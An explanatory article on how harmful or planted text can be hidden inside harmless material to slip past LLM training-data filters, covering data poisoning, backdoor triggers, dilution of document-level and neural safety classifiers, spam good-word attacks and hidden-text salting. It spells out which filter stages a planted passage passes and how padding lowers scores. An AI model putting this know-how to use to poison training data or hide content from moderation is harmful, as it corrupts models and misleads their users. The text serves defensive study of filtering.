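# Hiding Harmful Content in Harmless Material to Evade Training-Data Filters

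## What does it mean to hide harmful content from a training-data filter?

Developers train language models mostly on text from the public web. Before training, they run this text through filters, which are programs that remove spam, gibberish, duplicates and sometimes material on dangerous subjects such as weapons. Hiding harmful content from a training-data filter means placing it inside something harmless, so that the filter keeps the whole item and the model learns from all of it. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training data to make a model trained on it behave as the attacker wants.

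Developers train a model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of general text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, to shape how it responds. Developers use web pages mainly for pretraining, so they do most of their filtering before that phase.

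A commenter on a web page with a lentil soup recipe might falsely claim that Citroen makes more reliable cars than Renault, intending the comment for a future language model to read. The recipe page is the carrier, the harmless document that contains the harmful content, and the comment is the planted passage. Splicing means putting the passage into the carrier so that a crawler collects both as one item. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used this same pair of brands in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* when they tested comment sections as a way into training data. A model's preference between car brands matters little, but a false medical claim could enter training data the same way.

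### One page through the pipeline

First, a crawler (a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds) fetches the recipe page. Many developers skip crawling and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its open model family Olmo 3. Its pipeline is a good example because the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives document counts for almost every stage. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024, holding 252.6 billion documents.

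Next, text extraction turns the page's code into the plain text that a model trains on, dropping menus, buttons and layout. The recipe page is reduced to lines of text containing the title, ingredients, method and comments. Apart from a stray username, little in those lines shows where the cook's text ends and the visitors' comments begin. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines do not distinguish a page's own content from what visitors have added.

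The table lists the stages that follow. Percentages are shares of the 252.6 billion starting documents. The later rows give document counts before and after each stage.

| Stage in *Olmo 3* | What it looks at | What it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Banned words in the web address | Whole page | 0.9% |
| Length filter | Very short or very long text | Whole page | 40.4% |
| Symbol filter | Too few letters and digits | Whole page | 22.1% |
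| Repetition filter | Text repeated within the page | Whole page | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Lines full of numerals or stock phrases | Lines, or the page if nothing is left | 2.8% |
| Language filter | Probability that the text is English | Whole page | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Share of odd-looking sentences | Whole page | 3.7% |
| Exact deduplication | Identical text elsewhere | Whole page | 38.7 to 12.8 billion |
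| Near-duplicate removal | Heavy overlap with another page | Whole page | 12.8 to 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Long stretches that recur across pages | The stretch | 9.8 to 9.7 billion |
| Topic and quality scoring, then sampling | Subject, and likeness to good text | Whole page | 9.7 to 3.15 billion |

About one page in eighty makes it into the final mix, and the filtering is a severe test for badly made pages. Nine of the eleven stages filter at the document level, which means each one applies a single score or rule and keeps or drops the whole page. The other two stages cut clutter from within a page. The line clean-up deletes phrases like "items in cart", and the repeated-passage stage targets headers and footers. Neither checks whether a sentence about cars is true.

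The recipe page passes most of these filters easily. An address filter does not examine the text. *FLUX* (2026) describes another recent pipeline, whose address filter rejects any site on a public blocklist before any content is analyzed, and a respectable cookery site is not on such a list. The page is also long enough, in English, and made up mostly of real words.

Olmo 3's sentence rules come closest to examining the page piece by piece. They flag sentences that have many capitalised words or match a list of suspect patterns, then discard the page if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least a fifth of them are flagged. On a page of forty sentences, seven could be flagged and the page would stay. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model for phones whose word filter also works by ratio, so that it doesn't discard documents with only isolated profanities. This is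 a sensible way to avoid removing harmless documents, but it also leaves room for a short harmful passage planted in a long, harmless document.

A quality classifier, a small program that scores text by the words in it, then gives the whole recipe page a single score. Olmo 3's developers trained theirs on collections of instructions, chats and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, with 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text for contrast. The score puts the page in one of twenty quality tiers within its topic, and the tier determines how many times the page appears in the training data. In an example the developers give, they remove the bottom 40% of pages and include each of the top 5% seven times. Whole pages are copied, so anything inside a top-tier page is copied too. Some of those pages were used again in midtraining, a shorter second phase after pretraining, in which more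 than a fifth of the 100 billion tokens came from high-scoring Common Crawl pages.

Some developers also run a safety filter before training, using a blocklist or classifier to remove text on dangerous or prohibited subjects. *Olmo 3* lists no such classifier among the stages for web text, where unwanted subjects are blocked largely by web address. For training, the developer packs the surviving documents into long sequences, and the model learns to predict each token in turn, treating the comment's tokens the same way as the recipe's.

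Other pipelines have similar parts in a different order. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) puts the address check before text extraction, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus for open research, starts with deduplication, then applies separate quality and content filters, and finishes by removing repeated paragraphs. The newest of these pipelines, described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), sorts pages by subject early on and gives each subject its own rules. Reflection's engineers had found that a widely used set of rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text they kept. Under their own rules, the first round of filtering removed 68% of general English text but only 15% of text on science and engineering. Whether a planted passage gets through these stages therefore depends heavily on the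 material that carries it and hardly at all on what the passage claims.

### Poor text and dangerous text

A quality filter removes text that looks badly written, repetitive or uninformative, so it can disagree with a safety filter about the same page. It may reject a clumsy but harmless forum post about gardening and give a high score to a clear manual for something terrible. Reflection's engineers ran into this when they built a test for their own quality classifier. The hard cases they picked by hand included well-written documents on taboo subjects.

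The same test suggests that quality classifiers can be unreliable even at judging quality. It measured the probability that a classifier ranks a good document above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two widely used open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. Reflection chose the test set, which was small and deliberately difficult, so the gap probably overstates its classifier's advantage. Still, if two standard classifiers struggle to tell good pages from bad ones in hard cases, there is little reason to rely on them to find a well-written lie.

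Graf and colleagues point out that quality filters exist to remove low-quality or non-natural text, and that their designers did not have adversarial insertions in mind. An attacker who writes fluent prose and puts it on a page of decent quality is producing the kind of text these filters score highly.

Safety filters look at subject matter, and most published ones also classify each document as a whole. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filter that Anthropic tested. It uses a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removes those above a threshold. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines a list of about 6,000 terms with a classifier. It is hard to know how common such filters are. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that most leading laboratories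 do some basic filtering for safety, but EleutherAI complained in 2025 that none of the model providers who mention such filtering describe their methods or how much they remove.

The car comment would pass any of these safety filters, since car brands are not a prohibited subject. The filters are designed to detect content such as weapon instructions, but a few sentences of instructions in the middle of a long, innocent document may not change the document's overall score enough for it to be filtered out.

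### What an attacker might want

People who plant text in training data can have different aims. One is to teach a model what its developer filtered out of the training data. Chen and colleagues, for example, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. EleutherAI screened more than 400 million general training documents for biology used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed those its filter flagged.

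Anyone who holds a copy of the model can more easily fine-tune it on the missing material directly. EleutherAI tried this with 300 million tokens of biology papers, and its filtered models regained some of their lost performance but stayed below the unfiltered one. Splicing makes more sense for an attacker who has no access to the model and can only write on the web.

The car comment has a different aim, which is to shift a model's beliefs or preferences. The attacker wants the model to favour a brand, repeat a false claim or speak badly of a person in its answers to ordinary users. Graf and colleagues compare this with propaganda campaigns, except that the text first reaches crawlers rather than people.

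An attacker may instead want a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored model might answer normally unless the question contains a particular nonsense word, and then produce garbage or comply with a request it would usually refuse. Ordinary testing is likely to miss this because the testers don't know the word.

The attacker's aim affects how much of the planted passage has to survive. A claim about cars can influence a model in almost any wording, but a backdoor needs its trigger intact. This matters because some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased planted text in this way, most of the preference claims survived, but nearly all the triggers were lost.

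### Getting in and having an effect

Evasion means getting an item past a filter, while poisoning, in the strict sense, means changing the model. Much laboratory work on poisoning involves no evasion, because the researchers write planted examples straight into the training set. Someone posting comments under recipes needs both, because the comments have to get into the corpus and then affect the model trained on it.

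Graf and colleagues keep these two questions apart. For the first, they break the journey into steps and multiply the probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page accepts a comment) × P(the comment appears in the extracted text) × P(the page survives filtering)

The last two terms of the formula represent the evasion. The product was about 0.13% for pages sampled from Common Crawl, with simulated comments and Olmo 3's filters. The formula covers only what enters the corpus, not what a model learns from it.

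For the second question, they did not use the web and instead trained small models on data with planted comparisons mixed in at fixed rates. The comparisons covered the two car makers, a pair of aircraft manufacturers and a pair of vaccine makers. When planted text made up 0.1% of training tokens, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After they fine-tuned both models on ordinary chat and safety examples, the poisoned model's rate fell to 54.0% and the clean model's to 51.3%.

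The poison worked on the pretrained model, but its effect had mostly disappeared from the version that resembles what users talk to. I would not take much reassurance from that, since these models are tiny by current standards (Beam has about 500 billion parameters) and a preference between brands is only one kind of effect. The result does show that a survival figure alone is not enough to judge how dangerous an attack is.

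### Harmful passages that nobody planted

Filters would face much of this problem even without an attacker. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimated that between 2.1 and 4.1% of pages were toxic in samples of Common Crawl and two corpora built from it, C4 and FineWeb. They counted pages that promote harms such as hatred, self-harm and crime, but not pages that only discuss them. The makers of C4 and FineWeb had already filtered both corpora. The figures are approximate because the language model that labelled the pages caught 79% of the toxic pages in a small set marked by experts. They also count whole pages, so they don't show how many harmful paragraphs appear in pages judged safe.

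Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and labelled text token by token. One of their sample documents is an article about growing vegetables in water, which mentions E. coli and salmonella in half a sentence and then returns to saving energy. A document-level filter must either discard the whole article, losing a lot of harmless text because of one clause, or keep all of it, including that clause.

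Keeping a harmful passage in the training data may have a downside, because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that Radford and others trained in 2019 on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a few words of French, and the researchers later found that the model had learned basic French.

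## Why does adding harmless words get a bad message past a filter?

A filter that gives a whole document one score combines evidence from every part of it, including the harmless parts. Adding harmless material can therefore lower the score without any change to the harmful content. This effect, known as dilution, first became a practical problem in email. Statistical filters had learned which words indicate spam, and spammers responded by padding their advertisements with words from ordinary correspondence.

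### How a filter adds up words

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The filter starts from a collection of messages that people have labelled, and counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It then scores a new message with a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

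The first term reflects how common spam is. Each word then adds a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the threshold is zero and the logarithms are base 2. A word that is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 3 to the score. A message with four such words scores 12, or odds of about 4,000 to 1 that it is spam. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam subtracts 1. Adding thirteen of these words lowers the score to −1, and the message passes the filter with all four spam words still in it.

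Maximum entropy filters, also known as logistic regression filters, add up word weights in the same way but learn them differently. Naive Bayes sets each weight from that word's own counts, while a maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as it can. In both, enough words with opposing weights can outweigh any single word. Word order doesn't affect the sum, so a spammer can put the padding at the bottom of the message or in text the recipient never sees.

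Filters for training data work on longer texts, where the imbalance can be much greater. Imagine a 2,000-token web page that contains a 100-token planted passage. A classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 would give the passage 0.95 on its own, and the rest of the page 0.02. If the filter averages over all the tokens, the page scores:

(100 × 0.95 + 1,900 × 0.02) / 2,000 = 0.0665

This page's average score is far below a threshold of 0.5. The passage would have to fill about 52% of the page to raise the average that high. The developer could catch the page by lowering the threshold to 0.06, but this would also remove every harmless page whose text scores slightly higher than usual, such as a nursing handbook.

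### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to different users. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, which is a high rate of false positives (harmless items that a filter wrongly removes), but some of these came from users' labelling mistakes.

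They then worked out from the filters' weights how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words will help, while in an active attack the spammer sends test messages and learns which ones the filter blocks.

| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages needed | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
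| At random from a dictionary | None | Padding backfires | Padding backfires |
| Common English words | None | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary text than in spam | None | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| The first helpful words that testing turns up | About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| The most helpful words that testing turns up | About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to spam made it easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them that unusual words had become a sign of spam. Carefully guessed words worked far better, although their effectiveness depended on where they came from. The list taken from news articles worked best against the naive Bayes filter but worst against the maximum entropy filter.

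The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, but adding nine well-chosen words got spam past it half the time. It had learned very large weights for some words. The word it weighted most strongly as a sign of legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message nearly two-thirds of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for the equivalent word in the naive Bayes filter. A filter's accuracy on ordinary material is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop someone who is trying to get past it.

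John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian spam filter called POPFile, doubted that padding was much of a threat. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recalled adding random words to spam and finding that only 0.04% of the padded messages reached the inbox. He had also found a small set of words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 test messages to a single user. He pointed out that opinions followed commercial interests. Two companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that padding worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter claimed that it didn't. His work on POPFile gave him an interest of his own. After reviewing the published experiments, he concluded that the threat was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

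He and Lowd and Meek agree about random words, but an earlier experiment got mixed results. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded one short spam message in thousands of ways and ran the results through two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes labelled 943 of 1,000 messages as legitimate when they were padded with 100 common English words, and even 400 random dictionary words got 858 of 1,000 through. Critics objected that the test messages had hardly any header information, such as sender and routing details, which real filters rely on heavily. The experiment used only one source message and two filters, so it can't show how often padding works in general, but it does show that two filters from the same period can respond to it very differently.

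Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays helped popularize Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that padding should fail. As Graham-Cumming reports it, the words that count as strongly innocent are the names of your friends and the terms you use at work, which a spammer can't know. This argument is good for a filter trained on one person's mail but much weaker for the Hotmail filters, which Lowd and Meek trained on everyone's mail together because each user had labelled so few messages. A filter for a training corpus is also shared, so it lacks the private vocabulary that Graham's argument depends on.

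Graham-Cumming's other defence was to deny the spammer feedback, for instance by blocking the remote images that reveal when someone has opened a message. An attacker who posts text on the web gets little such feedback, since a crawler doesn't report whether a page passed the filter. But if the developer has published the filter, the attacker can test text against it directly.

Most of these experiments added loose words, while splicing joins a harmful passage to a coherent document. The nearest equivalent to splicing in the spam literature is a 2005 study by Webb and colleagues, summarised in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008). Webb's team combined spam with portions of real legitimate messages and tested four filters on a collection of about a million emails. The filters reached up to 98% accuracy on normal mail, but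 only 50 to 75% on the combined messages. Lowd and Meek had considered detecting padding by looking for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea because a spammer could easily turn the list into plausible text.

### When the filter learns from the attack

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87% less spam when the messages were padded, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. They then added padded spam to the training data, with extra copies to give it more weight. After that, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not the new messages were padded, because they no longer treated the words that spammers overused as signs of legitimate email.

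The test favoured the defender because the padding in the new messages came from the same 1,000-word lists as the padding in the training data. Jorgensen and colleagues found the same benefit in their own experiments and warned that it depends on spammers reusing their words. Lowd and Meek also acknowledged this assumption, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can adapt faster than spammers find new words.

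Retraining also lets spammers influence the filter. If a filter learns from padded spam that "meeting" and "invoice" are signs of spam, it may start to block ordinary mail containing those words. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which common English words in the training and test spam had this effect. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

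*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a data-poisoning attack on the SpamBayes filter. The attacker sends messages containing a huge range of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the victim switches it off, which lets all the spam through.

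The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that a filter this inaccurate would be useless to most users.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Each attack message contained tens of thousands of words, and at 2% of messages the attack text was 6.4 times as long as all the original mail. At 1%, it would have made up roughly three-quarters of the text in the training set. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance but argue that people are more likely to notice the number of messages. A poisoning rate measured in documents can differ enormously from one measured in tokens, so it is useful to check which is being reported.

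They also tried a narrower attack, meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. They tested only 20 targets, so this percentage is rough.

One of their defences tested each new message by training a small filter with and without it, then rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse. The test caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage would appear only when the targeted message arrived, and the test couldn't include that message. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all the spam then landed in SpamBayes's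 "unsure" category.

Graham-Cumming had tried the opposite trick on a simple Bayesian filter that retrained itself on every message. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, to weaken its evidence against the usual spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through. Ruining a filter's ability to recognize good mail took only about a hundred messages, so how practical it is to poison a filter evidently depends on the attacker's goal.

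The classifiers that score training data also learn from examples, some of which come from the web. In principle, anyone who can get text into those examples could distort the filter before it scores any of the corpus.

### Scoring the parts separately

A filter can also avoid dilution by scoring parts of a document separately. Suppose the developer cuts the 2,000-token page into twenty segments of 100 tokens and removes the page if any segment scores above 0.5. If the planted passage fits exactly into one segment, that segment scores 0.95, and the page is removed regardless of what the other 1,900 tokens contain.

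The passage might instead be split evenly between two segments. Each would then average 0.485, and the page would narrowly pass the filter. Overlapping segments prevent this. If a new segment begins every 50 tokens, one of them always contains at least 75 tokens of the passage and averages about 0.72 or more. But the filter then has to score nearly twice as many segments.

Every extra segment is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, and that its errors are independent of one another. A clean page with twenty segments survives only if all twenty pass, so the chance of losing it is:

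1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

The filter would remove about 18% of clean twenty-segment pages. At the same error rate, it would have an 87% chance of removing a clean text of 20,000 tokens, or 200 segments. To lose only 1% of the clean twenty-segment pages, the developer would need an error rate of about 0.05% per segment, but a threshold strict enough to achieve that would let more planted passages through.

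Real errors tend to cluster on the same pages. An article about food poisoning might set off the filter in five places, but the developer loses only one page. The true loss would therefore usually be below 18%, though how far below depends on the corpus.

Jorgensen and colleagues built an email filter on this principle. They treated each message as a bag of parts and called it spam if at least one part was spam. Their method, multiple instance learning, needs labels only for whole messages and works out for itself which parts are responsible. It calculates:

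P(message is spam) = 1 − the product, over all parts, of P(part is legitimate)

They tried four ways of dividing a message. The simplest cut it in half. Another ignored position and sorted the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and those that were neutral. The other two each produced two parts by comparing the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

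They sorted 36,674 emails by date and divided them into eleven batches, then trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch. They set each filter to a precision of 0.9 and measured recall, the share of spam it caught.

| Filter | Recall with no added words | Recall after 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
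| Support vector machine (another standard classifier) | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Parts based on average spam and legitimate messages (two versions) | 0.938 and 0.974 | 0.607 and 0.565 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam had padding, so a filter that caught all the unpadded spam and missed the rest would have a recall of about 0.5. The standard filters came close to this. The padding barely affected the filter that sorted words by type, because the added words went into the legitimate group and left the evidence in the spam group unchanged. When there was no attack, however, this filter caught slightly less spam than the standard filters.

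Cutting messages in half was much less reliable. It worked well with up to about 50 added words, but with more padding the good words outweighed the spam in both halves. When the researchers scattered the padding through the message, recall fell further, to 0.506. Segments help only if they are small enough for the harmful material to dominate at least one, and an attacker can make this harder by spreading that material out.

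Even sorting by type did not always work. The researchers simulated a spammer who knew exactly which words the filter used and added every word that would help a message pass to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.743 for their best filter and below 0.06 for the standard ones. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, but thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know so much.

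A more drastic solution is to ignore evidence of innocence altogether. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spam words alone, padding had no effect on the filter, but its recall never rose above 0.723. Innocent words are useful evidence when nobody is manipulating them, since a message that mentions both a mortgage and your sister's birthday probably isn't spam. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) takes a similar approach with neural networks, using weights that can't be negative so that an added word can never make a message look more legitimate. This is meant to force spammers to write substantially new spam, which takes more effort than padding old spam.

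### Neural filters and long documents

Most recent safety classifiers are neural networks that process words in context. They can give one alarming sentence far more weight than the paragraphs around it, instead of simply averaging. In principle, such a filter could find a harmful passage in a document of any length.

In practice, safety classifiers can miss much more harmful text when the harmless text around it is longer. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 classifiers that developers use to screen chatbot conversations. They placed short samples, some harmful and some harmless, inside Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As length increased, the share of harmful samples that the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Their performance on harmless samples hardly changed, so most of the new errors let harmful text through.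 The strongest model at full length, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, still caught 69% of harmful samples, down from 84%, while several others caught fewer than one in ten.

To test whether long inputs are difficult for these models whatever they contain, the researchers ran a control in which copies of the harmful sample filled the whole text. Detection fell from 85% to 68% in the control, and from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. Length alone therefore reduces detection somewhat, but dilution reduces it considerably more. The researchers saw a similar decline when they replaced the Wikipedia text with chat logs, computer code or Chinese text.

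The classifiers also behaved quite differently from a filter that simply averages scores. When the harmful sample made up less than 0.5% of the text, they still caught about a third of the cases. The averaging filter in the earlier example would have caught none.

Chen, Wu and Hu looked for an explanation in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the output. As the text grew 128-fold, total attention on the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five in the six models they examined. The sample still received much more attention than its share of the text would suggest, but often not enough for the models to flag it. As attention fell, the gap between the models' internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe" narrowed and sometimes reversed. Showing the classifiers only the harmful sample raised detection from 48% to 70%. Showing them only the same amount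 of random filler lowered it to 24%, so the shorter length did not explain the improvement.

General-purpose language models have similar trouble. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small open models to pick out the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in numbered lists. They had several uses in mind, including cleaning pretraining corpora. As they added harmless sentences, the models missed more of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. The models estimated fairly well how many harmful sentences a list contained, but often chose the wrong ones. The lists were random collections of social media posts and comments, so it isn't clear how well the models would do with a harmful passage that fits naturally into an article.

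Position can also matter. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's main tests, the models found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, report a much more extreme effect in spam filters built on the language models BERT and GPT-2. When they put good words at the start of spam messages, every message got through. When they put the same words at the end of messages from the Enron email collection, no more than about 5% of the spam got through. Tang and Li attribute this to earlier text influencing how a model interprets what follows. A simpler explanation may be that they cut every message to its first 32 tokens. Good words at the start could have pushed most of the spam out of the filter's input, and good words at the end would often have been cut off.

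Jorgensen and colleagues had run into the same problem with a filter based on data compression. The filter seemed to resist padding quite well until they noticed that it discarded everything after the first 2,500 bytes, which could include the added words. When they let it process 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 0.627. In a training-data filter, a length limit creates the opposite danger, because the filter doesn't score a planted passage beyond the limit, however obvious the passage is.

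Splitting the text helps neural filters too. Chen, Wu and Hu cut documents into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged a document if any piece looked unsafe, choosing the piece size to suit each classifier and text length. On their main test, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65 to 82 out of 100 across six classifiers. Splitting made little difference for classifiers that already performed well on long texts, and it required more computation.

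Checking very small pieces of text brings back the problem of false positives. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave single sentences from online comments to Llama 3, one of the models they tested, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. From their figures, it must have flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences. If those errors were independent, almost every harmless page of twenty sentences would have at least one sentence wrongly flagged.

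Some newer methods avoid rerunning the classifier on every piece. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a filter that processes the whole text once and samples the model's internal state every 256 tokens. This filter moderated long texts better than the other variants that relied on internal states. Token-level filtering is more fine-grained and scores every token separately.

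## What goes wrong when the filter and the reader see different text?

Scoring a document in small pieces helps only if those pieces contain the text the reader gets. Emails and web pages may not meet this condition, because their source code contains both words and instructions for displaying them. A mail program or browser follows the instructions to produce what a person sees, a step called rendering. The instructions can shrink some words to nothing, match their colour to the background or leave them out, so a filter that processes the source code may score text that nobody reads.

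### Hidden text in email

Hidden text salting means adding text the recipient can't see to an email's source code, so that security software misjudges the message. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported in January 2025 that the practice had grown in the second half of 2024.

Salt can dilute a message like the good words spammers added twenty years ago, but the recipient doesn't see it, so the sender no longer has to worry about the padding looking odd. Salt can also split up the text a filter searches for. If the sender puts invisible characters in the middle of a company's name, the recipient still sees the name, but a filter searching for that exact string misses it.

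Cisco Talos monitored the practice from March 2024 to July 2025 and found salt most often in the message body, but also in attachments, headers and the preview text that an inbox shows after the subject line. One phishing email looked entirely English, but its hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection. Such an error can mislead any spam filter that relies on the detected language. Other senders scattered irrelevant comments through the code of attachments to hinder automatic inspection.

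The analysts also showed that salt could mislead a language model. When they gave the source code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a little hidden text changed its assessment of the message from neutral to positive. More hidden text changed the email's apparent purpose from requesting an action to scheduling a meeting. The two examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the trick works, and the analysts call the effect on email security underexplored.

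They searched messages from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for nine display settings that can hide content. These settings were much more common in spam and other threats than in legitimate messages. The sample consisted of messages that Cisco's customers had reclassified, so it probably over-represents mail that the software had misclassified. It is better suited to this comparison than to estimating how much email contains hidden text.

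Barracuda, which sells email security, reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million salted phishing attacks since April. They belonged to a retail-themed campaign that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. The hidden text consisted of random stories and project notes, full of words like "puppy" and "book". The count covers only what Barracuda's own products caught, with no figure for the total mail scanned, so we can't calculate a rate. Barracuda also points out that generative AI lets senders write different hidden text for every message, which makes it harder to recognise a campaign by that text.

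### Why not just reject hidden text?

As a defence, Barracuda recommends judging a message by what its recipient would see and checking for differences between the displayed message and its source code.

Legitimate senders also hide content. Marketing emails often contain invisible tracking images. Many also include one layout for phones and another for larger screens, and the mail program shows the one that fits and hides the other. Cisco Talos's comparison counted these cases, so some of the legitimate messages with hidden content contained no salt.

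A filter that rejected everything containing hidden text would remove mostly harmless material. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. After they removed routine markers left by software tools, 3.4% of the items contained text that the site doesn't display. Most of this text was harmless, such as notes to human editors. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI systems, of which only 43 were attacks on someone else's system. Rejecting every item with hidden text would have removed about 114,000 items for each attack stopped.

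Ignoring hidden text does much less harm than rejecting the message that contains it. Cisco Talos suggests stripping it out before the message reaches the rest of the security software. The recipient still gets the original email, and leaving a tracking image or spare layout out of the analysis does no harm. But the software still has to detect all the hidden text, and Barracuda found that senders were combining several ways of hiding the same passage so that it stayed hidden if one of them failed.

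*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector for hidden text in web pages and PDFs, and argues that detection shouldn't depend on how the text was hidden. An author can make text transparent, cover it with an image or place it beyond the edge of the page, and a checker with a separate rule for each trick will miss any new one. Comparing the stored text with the displayed page avoids this problem but requires rendering every document.

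### Text that visitors don't see

A salted email hides harmless text alongside a visible harmful message. An attacker who targets training data might do the opposite, hiding a planted passage in a page that looks harmless to visitors. The passage can still reach a model trained on the page's text, but the site's owner and visitors, the people most likely to notice and delete it, never see it.

Whether the passage reaches the model depends on which version of the page the developer collects. Common Crawl saves a page's static source code, which the server sends before a browser runs any scripts. Graf and colleagues contrast this with crawlers that load each page in a real browser and save the result. Some material, including most adverts, appears only after the scripts have run, so adverts are a poor route into training data. Comments are usually in the static code. When the researchers posted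 a test comment on their own copy of a WordPress site, it appeared identically in the static code, the rendered page and the extracted text.

Text extraction then creates another version. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the tool that produced the plain text for Olmo 3's corpus, makes it possible to predict what would happen to different parts of the lentil soup page:

| Text on the page | Static source code | Page in a browser | Main text extracted by Resiliparse |
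|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Present | Visible | Kept |
| Visitor's comment | Usually present | Visible | Usually kept |
| Navigation menu | Present | Visible | Removed |
| Advert from an ad network | Empty placeholder | Visible | Absent |
| Description of a photo, for screen readers | Present | Not normally shown | Kept by default |
| Programmer's comment in the code | Present | Not shown | Removed |
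| Sentence hidden by styling | Present | Not shown | Sometimes kept |

The last row is uncertain because Resiliparse removes invisible elements only when it can detect them without rendering the page. Some styling makes them easy to detect, but whether a sentence is visible can also depend on a script, an overlapping image or the colour of the box behind it.

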